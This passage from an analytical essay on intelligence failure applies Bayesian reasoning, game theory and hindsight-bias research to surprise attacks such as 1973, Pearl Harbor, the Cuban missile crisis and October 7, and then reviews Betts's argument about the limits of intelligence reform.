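The southern president should order an alert when the probability of an attack, multiplied by the loss the alert would avert, exceeds the cost of the alert. If an alert costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, she should order it when the probability of an attack is above 1/20, or 5%.

When the chance of attack is 4.3%, an alert costs 1 and averts an expected loss of only 0.86. Over 10,000 weeks, ordering an alert every time the pattern appeared would cost 209 and avert losses of 180. A perfect reasoner in the president's position would therefore never order one on this evidence, and all ten attacks would take the south by surprise. Inquiries would find that the files contained a warning before nine of them.

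This depends heavily on the stakes. If an alert averted a loss of 30, the threshold would fall to 3.3%, and the same 4.3% would justify calling up the army. A smaller precaution, such as moving one battalion to the river, might cost 0.1 and avert a loss of 4, which would make it worthwhile at any probability above 2.5%. In early October 1973, Israel sent an armoured brigade to the Golan Heights although Military Intelligence did not expect war, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. INSS gives this reinforcement much of the credit for saving the Golan.

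An alert can also make an attack more likely. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examines how two rational opponents can become more dangerous to each other because each fears that the other will attack out of fear. If the north might mistake a southern mobilization for preparation to attack, the president has to weigh that risk. On the day of the 1973 attack, Israel kept its tanks out of their forward positions partly because it worried that Egypt would misread their advance.

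### A miss without a mistake

If the president stands down when the estimated chance of attack is 4.3% and the north then attacks, that is a miss, but the south's analysts have made no mistake, because an attack will sometimes follow an estimate of 4.3%.

Between 1974 and 1976, the CIA used Bayes' rule in regular reports on the risk of an Arab-Israeli war. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example in which an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. The Israeli finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks there is a 99% chance the minister would say this if an attack were planned and an 80% chance he would say it if not, so the estimate rises only to 12%. Schweitzer points out that an event that was only 10% probable one day may happen the next.

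One outcome therefore cannot show whether an estimate was sound. A better test is calibration, which means that events an analyst calls 4% likely happen about 4% of the time. But with one attack every 19 years, a proper test would take longer than anyone in the south will live. Real analysts also have to guess the likelihood ratios, since no state has seen enough attacks by the same enemy to measure them. Zlotnick answers this objection by arguing that analysts who write "probably" and "possibly" disagree just as much, but less visibly.

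A real mistake would be to count the base rate twice. Suppose an agent reports that northern troops have received live ammunition. The southern analysts may reasonably doubt the report because an attack is unlikely to begin with, but P already accounts for that. If they also lower L because they don't expect an attack, their initial doubt counts against the report twice. Zlotnick describes the same temptation among analysts in 1962, when Cuban refugees reported seeing missile-like objects near Havana. Analysts who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish found the refugees hard to believe.

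A truthful report of an enemy's intentions also becomes weaker evidence over time, because the enemy may change his mind. A perfect reasoner would therefore have given steadily less weight to the Egyptian documents behind Israel's Concept, even though they were authentic.

### What better evidence would change

Suppose the south also watches the northern railways. The north cancels civilian trains to make room for the army before half of all attacks, but it also cancels them in 5% of quiet weeks, usually because of snow. Cancellations are therefore ten times as likely before an attack as in a quiet week. If they occur together with the bridging pattern, the probability of an attack rises from 4.3% to about 31%.

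The president should now order an alert. Over 10,000 weeks, both signs appear together before four or five of the ten attacks and in about ten quiet weeks, so the south has roughly two false alarms for each attack it catches. It still misses more than half of the attacks, but that is much better than missing them all. The improvement required both better collection, because somebody had to watch the stations, and better analysis, because somebody had to see why trains mattered.

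The calculation works only if the signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether an attack is coming, seeing one sign does not make the other more likely. If the north cancels trains every time it moves its bridging units, including for exercises, the cancellations add no evidence once we have seen the units move. Similarly, the CIA was wrong to treat the Army's opinion of Iraq's aluminium tubes as independent support.

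More evidence of the same kind may also become less useful as a crisis grows. Zlotnick considers a large state that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the border. By then the only plausible alternative to an invasion is extreme pressure, which would also require the troops. Suppose earlier threats have raised the chance of a northern attack to 10%. If the north would move its bridging units in 90% of cases before an attack and in 80% when bluffing, the movement raises the estimate only to about 11%.

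According to INSS, American satellites clearly showed the Iraqi build-up before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but the United States, Kuwait and Israeli Military Intelligence all thought Iraq was trying to force concessions over an oil field.

### What deception would change

If the north started holding exercises in which bridging units drove to the river and back, the bridging pattern would appear in, say, 20% of quiet weeks instead of 2%. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 45 to 4.5, and the probability of an attack given this pattern alone would fall to about 0.45%.

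| What the south sees | Likelihood ratio | Probability of attack | Decision at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging pattern | 45 | 4.3% | Stand down |
| Bridging pattern and cancelled trains | 450 | 31% | Alert |
| Bridging pattern, with frequent exercises | 4.5 | 0.45% | Stand down |
| Bridging pattern and cancelled trains, with frequent exercises | 45 | 4.3% | Stand down |

Knowing about the deception does not restore the lost information, because the 0.45% estimate already assumes exact knowledge of how often the north stages exercises. Israeli analysts in 1973 knew that the Soviet Union had disguised its 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia as an exercise, but they could not infer from this whether Egypt was doing the same. A warning sign can also become less informative without any plan to deceive, as happened after the costly May 1973 alert and when Hamas activated Israeli SIM cards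 without attacking.

The south's best defence is to look for signs that are expensive to fake. The north can send a bridging regiment to the river every month fairly cheaply, but cancelling civilian trains every month would damage its economy, so the south would learn something if the north were willing to do it.

### An opponent who chooses the moment

In the example so far, the north attacks at random with fixed probabilities, but a real opponent chooses when to attack and when to deceive.

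In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studies when to use a resource that can produce a surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon. Using the resource risks exposing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapt the model to secret flaws in an enemy's computers. The owner sets a threshold and uses the resource only when the stakes reach it. Let q be the probability that they do so in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. S is the chance that the resource survives being used, and P, which no longer stands for prior odds, is the chance that it survives a year unused. The factor w discounts future gains. The value of the resource, V, is then

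V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV

which gives

V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

The best threshold maximizes V. In their example, a die roll sets each year's stakes, from 1 to 6, and w is 0.9. If the resource lasts indefinitely when unused but has only an even chance of surviving each use, the owner should use it on a 4 or higher. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that a few events matter far more than the rest, as in international politics, the owner should wait until the die rolls a 5 or a 6.

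A source's record may be least reliable when the stakes are highest. A double agent can send accurate reports about minor matters for years, then lie once about an invasion. An analyst who has checked 50 reports and found them all true will trust the next one too much. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be overconfident in their predictions of an opponent just when the stakes become large. A perfect reasoner would allow for this by trusting the agent less as the stakes rose, but would then also give less weight to an honest agent's most important warning.

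Axelrod also suggests that better observation may increase the potential for deception. For example, a state with excellent cameras might come to rely on them, and its enemy might learn what to put in front of them.

### Handel's paradox

Michael Handel, who taught strategy at the US Naval War College, noticed that an attack that looks suicidal can become less dangerous to carry out because the victim does not expect it or prepare for it. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) quotes him as saying "the greater the risk, the smaller it becomes." European officials reasoned like Handel's victim in 2022 when they thought invading Ukraine would damage Russia too much for it to try, although Russia hardly caught Ukraine unaware.

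Wirtz finds the paradox in Israel's response to Hamas's plan. Israeli officers correctly concluded that Hamas could not fight its way through an alert army. But Hamas planned to attack when the army was not alert, and on the holiday the border units were at half strength. The officers judged that no large attack would come, assuming the army would be ready for one, but that judgement was part of the reason the army was unready.

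A perfect reasoner would notice the circularity and assign risky attacks a higher probability. Brenner argues that an AI system could likewise learn to take the paradox into account but could not eliminate it. A simple game shows why. About once a year, the north has an opportunity to attack, and both sides must choose without seeing the other's choice. The south's payoffs follow from the costs used earlier.

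| | North attacks | North waits |
|---|---|---|
| South alerts | South −1, North −30 | South −1, North 0 |
| South stands down | South −20, North +10 | South 0, North 0 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the south always alerts, the north waits and the south wastes its money. If the south then stands down, the north attacks. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both act unpredictably. The north attacks 5% of the time, which gives the south the same expected loss whether it alerts or stands down. The south alerts 25% of the time, which makes the north's expected gain from attacking zero.

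Three-quarters of the attacks achieve surprise even though both players reason perfectly. If the north loses 90 instead of 30 when an attack fails, the south needs to be on alert only 10% of the time to cancel out the north's expected gain, and 90% of attacks achieve surprise. The more the attacker would lose from a failed attack, the less often the victim needs to guard against one, so Handel's paradox can arise without any error by the victim.

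The south can do better if it can commit in advance. If it credibly promised to go on alert on 26% of occasions, chosen at random, the north would lose on average by attacking, so it would always wait. The south's average yearly loss would be 0.26 instead of 1. But each alert would seem pointless because no attack ever came, and a government looking for savings would be tempted to cancel the next one.

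### The missiles in Cuba

The game assumes the opponent understands his own interests. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, thought opponents who did not were the harder problem.

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. On 19 September, while the missiles were on the way, American intelligence analysts issued an estimate concluding that the main purpose of the Soviet build-up there was to protect Fidel Castro's government. They recognised that missiles able to reach deep into the United States would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought that putting them in Cuba would be incompatible with Moscow's past practice and would require it to take much greater risks than before. They considered a submarine base more likely. On 14 October an American aircraft photographed the missile sites.

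*A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) defends the reasoning behind the estimate, though not its conclusion. Observers in Cuba sent more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months before the photographs. The CIA's inspector general later found eight that could be connected with the missiles. Kent thought that at most three of these should have made analysts stop and think, and none of the three had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly proved observers on the ground wrong, so any new report from them was weaker evidence. The Soviets were also hiding the operation, and restricted the planning to those who strictly needed to know (Heitchue, 2022).

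Without direct evidence, the analysts asked what Moscow would gain by putting missiles in Cuba. They judged that the United States would react strongly and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, must know it. They predicted the American reaction correctly but misjudged Khrushchev. Kent argues that no method lets analysts tell when an enemy is about to make "a dramatically wrong decision".

Kent is right that nobody could have predicted the mistake with confidence, but a good analyst could have given it a higher probability. The estimate said that a decision to send more offensive weapons would depend on whether Moscow thought it could do so without provoking an American military response. Analysts could then have asked how likely Moscow was to misjudge that. If the chance of a misjudgment was 20%, and Moscow would send missiles in half of those cases, the probability of missiles was at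 least 10%. Kent later speculated that the Soviets had seen weakness in the American response to setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos. American analysts already knew about all three when they wrote the estimate.

A 10% estimate would also have avoided the opposite error of predicting all the worst things an enemy could do, which Kent rightly criticizes. Leaders soon ignore such warnings, or panic. At 10% the missiles would still have been unlikely, but the danger was serious enough to justify looking harder. Instead, Brenner notes, a political disagreement over the risks kept American U-2 spy planes from flying over Cuba for 38 days.

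Kent's office also revised its estimates more slowly than a perfect reasoner, who would have changed the probability with every report. It did not normally recall an estimate just to change "probably" to "almost certainly", because it left small updates to the daily reports. Kent conceded that the later evidence could have led the office to soften "highly unlikely", though he doubted that this would have prompted urgent action.

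The agency's later verdicts are harsher than Kent's. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* counts the estimate among the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. In *The Perils of Analysis*, a critique of Kent's defence, Smith (2007) concludes that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them. John McCone, the CIA's director, had suspected that missiles were coming, so an American official could imagine it, but one correct suspicion does not show that he had better grounds for it. The estimate was probably less of a blunder on the evidence available in September than it looked in October.

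### When the evidence was stronger

Perfect reasoning is most limited when the evidence is weak, but in several of the six cases the evidence was much stronger than a single bridging pattern. Wirtz says Israel had a startling number of accurate signals before both the 1973 and 2023 attacks.

Even if the Egyptian and Syrian deployments had brought the probability of war only to 4.3% by 5 October 1973, an assumption generous to Zeira, news that the Soviet Union was evacuating its advisers' families should have raised it to about 47%. This assumes that the Soviet Union was 20 times likelier to evacuate them before a war than in another tense week. The 20 is a guess, but even a ratio of five would have given about 18%. Israel's threshold for mobilizing was probably well below 5%, given its dependence on reservists. Zeira's estimate of "lower than low" was therefore a mistake, and would have been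 one even if Egypt had not attacked.

In 2023 the evidence about the date was weaker, so a perfect reasoner might not have mobilized the army on the night of 6 October. But Hamas's plan, the rehearsals and that night's signs together more than justified a minor precaution. INSS notes that the forces around Gaza were not even put on the standard dawn alert.

The limit excuses more at Pearl Harbor, where the messages that the Americans had translated pointed to war but not to Hawaii.

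## How hindsight and uncounted successes distort the record

Almost everyone who has investigated the six cases already knew how they ended, and that knowledge can make warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The cases are famous because something went wrong, and nobody keeps a comparable list of attacks that intelligence helped to prevent.

### Judging an outcome one already knows

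The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. In 1975 he published three experiments on how people judge the past, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In the first experiment, about 370 students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events. One described a war that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Fischhoff split the others into four groups and gave each a different ending as fact, so most of them received a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

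In an experiment by Fischhoff, students who did not know how a conflict had ended put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who thought the British had won put it at 57.2%. Knowing an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 of his comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In terms of Bayes' rule, knowing the outcome had the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, which roughly doubles the odds.

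The news also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of British officers having "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. Wohlstetter had noticed the same thing in accounts of Pearl Harbor.

Raising the estimate can be reasonable, since an outcome is some evidence of how likely it was, as drawing a blue ball from an urn is some evidence that the urn holds many. Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments in which the outcome should have made no difference. In one, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. In the other, they had to guess how students who did not know it had answered. The bias hardly shrank, averaging 9.2 and 8.7 points. Official inquiries have much the same task as the students in the last experiment, since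 they must work out what other people could have seen at the time.

People's memory of their own forecasts is also unreliable. Before President Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of 15 possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Later they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) reports that after two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Among students asked after three to six months, the figure was 84%. The bias was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened.

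Misremembering a forecast makes it harder to learn from a surprise. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 30% chance and later remembers having said 50%. She may decide to prepare for any attack she thinks is at least 50% likely, and the next attack she gives a 30% chance will surprise her too.

### How large is the bias?

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The other failure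 may not be independent of this one, because both studies looked at symptoms of depression and their results are worded almost identically.

Many other researchers have studied the bias with different methods. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found an effect of 0.39 across 95 studies. The bias is therefore probably real but modest on average.

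Even a modest bias can reverse the verdict on a close decision. In the example of the two states across a river, the southern president correctly stands down when the chance of attack is 4.3%, because an alert is worthwhile only above 5%. If the north then attacks, an investigator whose hindsight doubles the odds will put the earlier chance at about 8% and conclude that she should have ordered the alert.

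Hindsight is a much weaker excuse for Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli Military Intelligence in 1973. On cautious assumptions, the evidence on 5 October made war about 47% likely. Halving the odds to allow for hindsight lowers that to about 31%, which is still far above any sensible threshold for mobilizing.

### Heuer's test for investigators

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, applied this research to intelligence in a 1978 article that the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) later republished. He argued that analysts remember their forecasts as better than they were, officials who read a report underestimate how much they learned from it, and investigators overestimate how easy a surprise was to foresee. Heuer slightly overstates the evidence. For example, he writes that knowing an outcome doubled its perceived probability, when it doubled the perceived odds, a smaller increase.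 His evidence about readers comes from quizzes on almanac facts, which Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found can produce unusually large effects. He also ran a small test on working analysts, but admits that the results were not clear-cut.

In the experiments Heuer describes, warning people about hindsight bias did not remove it. He suggests that investigators instead ask whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable from the same information. If Japan had bombed the Panama Canal in December 1941, investigators would have found that Japanese officials had been asking about naval installations in Panama, and might have called that the missed clue.

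Investigators can criticize some decisions without relying on how things turned out. For example, the CIA refused to get the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, although those specifications would have helped to show what the aluminium tubes were for. That was poor work whether or not Iraq had a nuclear programme.

### Signs that also appear in quiet times

Writers on intelligence failure often find that a superior dismissed a warning, as happened to a sergeant in Unit 8200 in 2023. The significance of such a dismissal depends on how often superiors dismiss similar warnings and nothing happens.

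Suppose that historians study 20 surprise attacks and find a dismissed warning before 18 of them. Another 980 crises ended quietly, and the historians did not study them. The table gives two possibilities for what they would have found in those crises.

| | Surprise attacks | Quiet crises, if dismissals are common | Quiet crises, if dismissals are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superior dismissed a warning | 18 | 882 | 98 |
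| No dismissed warning | 2 | 98 | 882 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 980 |

The historians' 20 cases are equally consistent with dismissed warnings being common and with their being rare. If dismissals are common, an attack follows 18 of 900 dismissed warnings, or 2%. That is the same rate as in crises without a dismissed warning, so knowing that a warning was dismissed doesn't help predict an attack. If dismissals are rare, an attack follows about 16% of dismissed warnings and only 0.2% of the other crises, so leaders should take a dismissed warning very seriously.

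On the night before the Hamas attack, Shin Bet officers checked whether Israeli SIM cards had been switched on in Gaza before, which was the right kind of comparison to make. Inquiries rarely compare dismissed warnings with earlier ones in this way. To know how badly the sergeant's superiors judged warnings in general, we would need to know how many equally confident warnings they had received about things that never happened. Her evidence still deserved attention, because she had matched Hamas's training to a written plan.

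### Studies that include successes

Some scholars have tried to add the missing successes to the record. Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway in June 1942. By then American codebreakers could read parts of the Japanese naval code, and they learned that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They suspected that this was Midway, an American base in the central Pacific. To check, they had the base report by radio, without encryption, that it was short of fresh water. They soon intercepted a Japanese message that AF was short of water. American carriers were waiting for the Japanese fleet, and their planes sank four of its carriers.

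Comparing Pearl Harbor with Midway is useful because the enemy and many of the American intelligence officers were the same. The comparison supports Levite's view that the Americans lacked decisive information in 1941. But the United States was already at war by June 1942, so its commanders had no trouble believing that Japan would attack. Better codebreaking was probably essential at Midway, but the comparison doesn't show that it would have been enough in peacetime.

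Uri Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott used a similar method in their 2017 book on intelligence success and failure, following the same country from one threat to the next. In the spring of 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed Richard Sorge's warnings of a German invasion. That autumn Sorge reported that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union, and Stalin moved troops from the east to defend Moscow. Because the leader and the spy were the same in both cases, the comparison rules out some explanations, such as that Stalin could never accept good intelligence. However, the German invasion had just shown Stalin the danger of ignoring Sorge, and the second report was also much more welcome.

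Erik Dahl included terrorist plots that the authorities stopped, so he had more successes to study than military history offers. Police can often show that a plot was real by producing suspects and weapons, but some of the plots might have failed anyway.

*Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that calling a whole case a success or a failure hides where the warning broke down. Ikani separately grades three things on a five-point scale from full success to complete failure: how well analysts understood the threat, how well the warning was communicated, and how receptive leaders were. The table shows the grades for three cases.

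| Case | Analysis | Communication | Leaders' reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 American election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, as seen by the EU | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

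In the American case, Dutch intelligence had broken into the Russian hackers' network and told the Americans in 2015 what it had found. That September an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee, which the hackers had targeted, and the operator transferred him to the general help desk. The employee who eventually spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee took nine months to cooperate fully. Calling this simply an intelligence failure would blame analysts for a problem that began after they had done their work.

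Ikani's grades make failures easier to diagnose, but they do not solve the selection problem, because all three cases involve a threat that became real. The grades also rely on hindsight, since anyone deciding whether British officials underestimated COVID-19 already knows how many people it killed.

### Warnings that prevent the attack

A good warning can also end up looking like a false alarm. If leaders believe it and prepare, the enemy may see the preparations and call off the attack. Ikani quotes an earlier writer, McCarthy, who thought this was true of most successful warnings.

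The river example shows how badly this can distort a record. Suppose the south orders an alert whenever it sees both northern bridging units moving and cancelled trains, and that each alert makes the north abandon any attack it was planning. Over 20,000 weeks the north plans 20 attacks. Both signs appear before nine of them, and also in about 20 weeks when the north is planning nothing. The south therefore orders about 29 alerts, and no attack follows any of them. The other 11 attacks come as surprises. The south has prevented nearly half of the attacks, but its record contains about 29 apparent false alarms, 11 misses and no visible successes.

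A worthless intelligence service could have a similar record of alerts and claim that it had deterred 29 attacks. The two services' countries would suffer different numbers of attacks, but comparing those numbers over 20,000 weeks would take almost four centuries.

Proving that a warning worked requires knowing that the enemy intended to attack and changed his mind because of the defender's preparations. Usually only the enemy's own records can show this. Israel's alert in May 1973, for example, could have been credited with deterring an attack if nobody had learned that Sadat postponed it for Syria's sake.

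Secrecy hides other successes. Ikani points out that successes are less visible than failures and often remain classified, because describing one may reveal the source behind it. The American warning about Ukraine in 2022 is an exception, partly because it failed to deter the invasion. If Putin had withdrawn his troops in February, many people in Paris and Berlin would have concluded that the Americans had been wrong again.

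### Scoring every forecast

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by scoring all of a service's forecasts, whether they came true or not. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) note that most intelligence organizations do not do this, and so do not know how accurate their forecasts are.

Canada is an exception. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. According to a page for the study's data, the reports came from the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves Canada's Privy Council Office. Each forecast gave a numerical probability, and subject experts judged whether the event had happened.

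The Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The variance that Mandel and Barnes report implies that either 40% or 60% of the events occurred, so someone who always gave the more common answer would have been right about 60% of the time. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from those that would not. Together, the analysts' forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes. The best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20%, but they answered different questions, so some of the gap may be because the Canadian analysts' questions were easier.

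The Canadians were also well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was greater on harder and more important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected much of it by, for example, treating a forecast of 75% as 90%. These adjustments reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

These results exclude about a fifth of the unit's numerical forecasts, because their outcomes were too unclear to score. They also exclude forecasts that used words such as "might" without giving a number. Accuracy remained good when Mandel and Barnes counted either group as uncertain.

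*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, covers 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". The researchers translated these words into numbers and again found that the forecasts were well calibrated but underconfident. They also tested whether the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy, and found no support for this. Forecasts that the reports presented as key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

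In an American forecasting tournament, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, some people were consistently more accurate than others, which would be unlikely if their success were luck. Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training in probability and working in teams that shared information. On questions like these, then, more capable analysts make better forecasts.

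The scores also suggest that learning only from famous failures can lead to the wrong reforms. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that training covers the risk of overconfidence but barely covers underconfidence. If analysts are already too cautious on most questions, telling all of them to be less certain will make their reports less useful. Israeli analysts became overcautious in this way after 1973.

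However, a high average score is weak evidence of skill at predicting surprise attacks. If five of the 1,514 Canadian forecasts had been about such attacks, getting all five wrong would have lowered the share of correct forecasts by only a third of a percentage point. One of the published examples gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Forecasts like that are usually right because wars are rare. Also, probably no enemy was trying to deceive Canadian analysts about most of the events they forecast.

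The Brier score, often used to grade forecasters, averages the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and the Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of war at 2% every week for the three years ending with the attack of October 1973. He would have been badly wrong in one week out of 156, and his score would have been about 0.007, roughly a tenth of the Canadians'. Researchers could have shown that he did not distinguish dangerous weeks from safe ones, but only after the war had started.

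## Whether intelligence failure is inevitable

Writers explain very different intelligence failures with the same few causes. The table shows how far each of them applies to the six cases.

| Case | Was the decisive information in hand? | Did the opponent deceive? | What wrong theory did the victim hold? | Did users press for an answer? | Was an alert costly? | Did leaders act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
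| Barbarossa, 1941 | Yes, including the date | Yes | Germany would make demands first | Yes, through fear of Stalin | It might have provoked Germany, but dispersing aircraft was cheap | Very little |
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | For war, but not for Hawaii | Yes, though writers dispute how much it mattered | Japan would attack only much farther west | No sign of it | Long patrols wore out planes and crews | Washington sent warnings, but Hawaii did little |
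| The 1973 war | Yes, by the last two days | Yes | Egypt would wait for better aircraft | No clear sign | Yes, as in May 1973 | Too late to call up the reserves in time |
| Iraq, 2002 | No | Saddam obstructed inspectors and kept Iran guessing | Iraq was hiding weapons | Disputed | There was no attack to prepare for | Yes, on a wrong estimate |
| Ukraine, 2022 | In Washington and London, but not in Paris or Berlin | Russia denied its plan | In Paris and Berlin, that Putin would avoid such a costly war | Probably in Moscow | Kyiv feared panic and a Russian pretext | Partly |
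| October 7, 2023 | The plan, but not the date | Yes | Hamas feared another war | Disputed | Yes for months of extra troops, but not for one night's alert | Only in small ways |

A wrong theory appears in every row, but this is less revealing than it looks, because anyone who is surprised must have expected something else. More importantly, in four cases (Barbarossa, 1973, Iraq and October 7) the theory persisted despite evidence that should have weakened it. At Pearl Harbor, little contradicted the belief that Hawaii was safe until the last ninety minutes. All six cases also involved some form of concealment, and precautions had drawbacks or risks before all five attacks. The quality of the information varied much more, as did pressure from users, which was clearest under Stalin and Putin. Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged the pressure on American analysts in 2002 unusually intense, while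 the official inquiries found no evidence of it. Israeli analysts made a comparable mistake in 1973 without any clear pressure, so pressure cannot be a necessary cause. Because most of these cases are famous for going wrong, even a factor found in every row may be just as common before successes.

### Betts's three barriers

Richard Betts published *Analysis, War, and Decision* after the Vietnam War and several congressional investigations of American intelligence. He argued that better organization could not prevent future failures, despite many reformers' hopes, because of three barriers to accurate analysis. A student essay in E-International Relations summarizes these barriers.

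He began with ambiguous evidence. Analysts often have too little information, or so much that it conflicts. Simplifying the evidence hides the uncertainty from readers, but reporting all of it leaves them to guess what it means. When the evidence is unclear enough, analysts and leaders fall back on intuition, which usually means what they already believed.

Ambiguous evidence produces ambivalent judgements. An analyst who cannot tell a bluff from preparations for an invasion may write that either is possible. This is honest, but it tells a president little that she did not know, and she can quote whichever half supports her policy. Betts described a similar pattern during the Vietnam War, when the military agencies gave more optimistic accounts than the CIA did and leaders tended to prefer the accounts that supported what they were already doing.

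Reforms could help with both problems, but Betts thought they decay. A new procedure takes time and money every day but helps only in a rare crisis. In quiet years, busy officials stop using it or cut its budget. Israel's experience after 1973 fits this well. By 2023 the Devil's Advocate unit had lost staff and influence, and Military Intelligence had stopped covering Gaza at night.

Even a perfect reasoner would miss some attacks when the evidence is weak. But Betts's argument is about real officials and agencies, whose reasoning is far from perfect and, he thought, will stay that way.

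### Remedies that create new errors

Betts also argued that most remedies for intelligence failure cause new errors while curing old ones. After a surprise attack, for example, a government may require worst-case analysis, in which analysts assume the worst about an opponent. They then raise more false alarms, and leaders may respond more slowly to a true warning than they would have before the reform.

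Assuming the worst can also lead analysts to see threats that do not exist. RAND's *A Perilous Dialogue of Pessimists* (2004) suggests this happened with Iraq. Intelligence agencies are always under pressure not to miss a disaster, and in 2002 policymakers were stressing the same danger that analysts were already inclined to exaggerate.

Competing teams fail in a different way. The political scientist Alexander George recommended that leaders hear advocates of several positions, and thought the advocates needed to be roughly equal in influence, information and bargaining skill. Betts replied that making them equal strengthens the wrong arguments as well as the right ones. The leader, who is rarely an expert, must choose between experts who disagree. If President Bush had listened to the CIA and the Department of Energy debate Iraq's aluminium tubes, he would have had to form his own opinion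 about alloys and wall thickness, and it would have been easier to choose the side that suited his policy.

Leaders can easily discount a devil's advocate, as Israel's may have done in 2023, but they can also take a far-fetched objection too seriously.

Reorganizations tend to swing between opposite goals. In 1994 the CIA discovered that its officer Aldrich Ames had been spying for Moscow. Betts recalls, in a passage described in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), that overseers then urged tighter limits on who could see information about secret operations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, reformers complained that the agencies had shared too little. One proposal was to create more centres where analysts from different agencies would work together. According to Dujmovic, Betts warned that such centres would reduce competition between analysts and create new barriers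 to sharing.

Two crises less than a year apart show why it is hard to find a rule that always helps. Before the October 1973 war, officials disregarded warning signs that contradicted finished analysis. During the 1974 Cyprus crisis, according to a Senate committee, American decision makers made the reverse mistake by concentrating on the latest raw reports instead of finished analysis. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped with Cyprus but made the 1973 mistake worse.

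The reforms proposed in Israel after the 1973 war included a more independent civilian agency and a stronger research department in the foreign ministry. The United States already had close equivalents of both, and it had also failed to predict the war.

A lesson that was correct about past wars can mislead analysts in the next one. James Clapper, a former American director of national intelligence, told The Daily Beast (*How Russia's War Revealed a Blindspot in U.S. Intelligence*) that the Americans had overestimated their allies' will to fight in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and underestimated their enemies'. In Ukraine they made the opposite mistake. An analyst who had learned to lower every estimate of a friendly army would have been even more wrong about Kyiv. A review of Betts's later book in The American Interest makes the general point that investigators tend to assume that if one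 course of action failed, its opposite would have succeeded.

These examples show that remedies have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits. Showing that would require comparing the failures a reform prevented with the failures it caused, and the prevented ones are very hard to count. Betts's argument is a good reason to expect less from reform, but it doesn't justify expecting no benefit at all.

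### The responsibility of leaders

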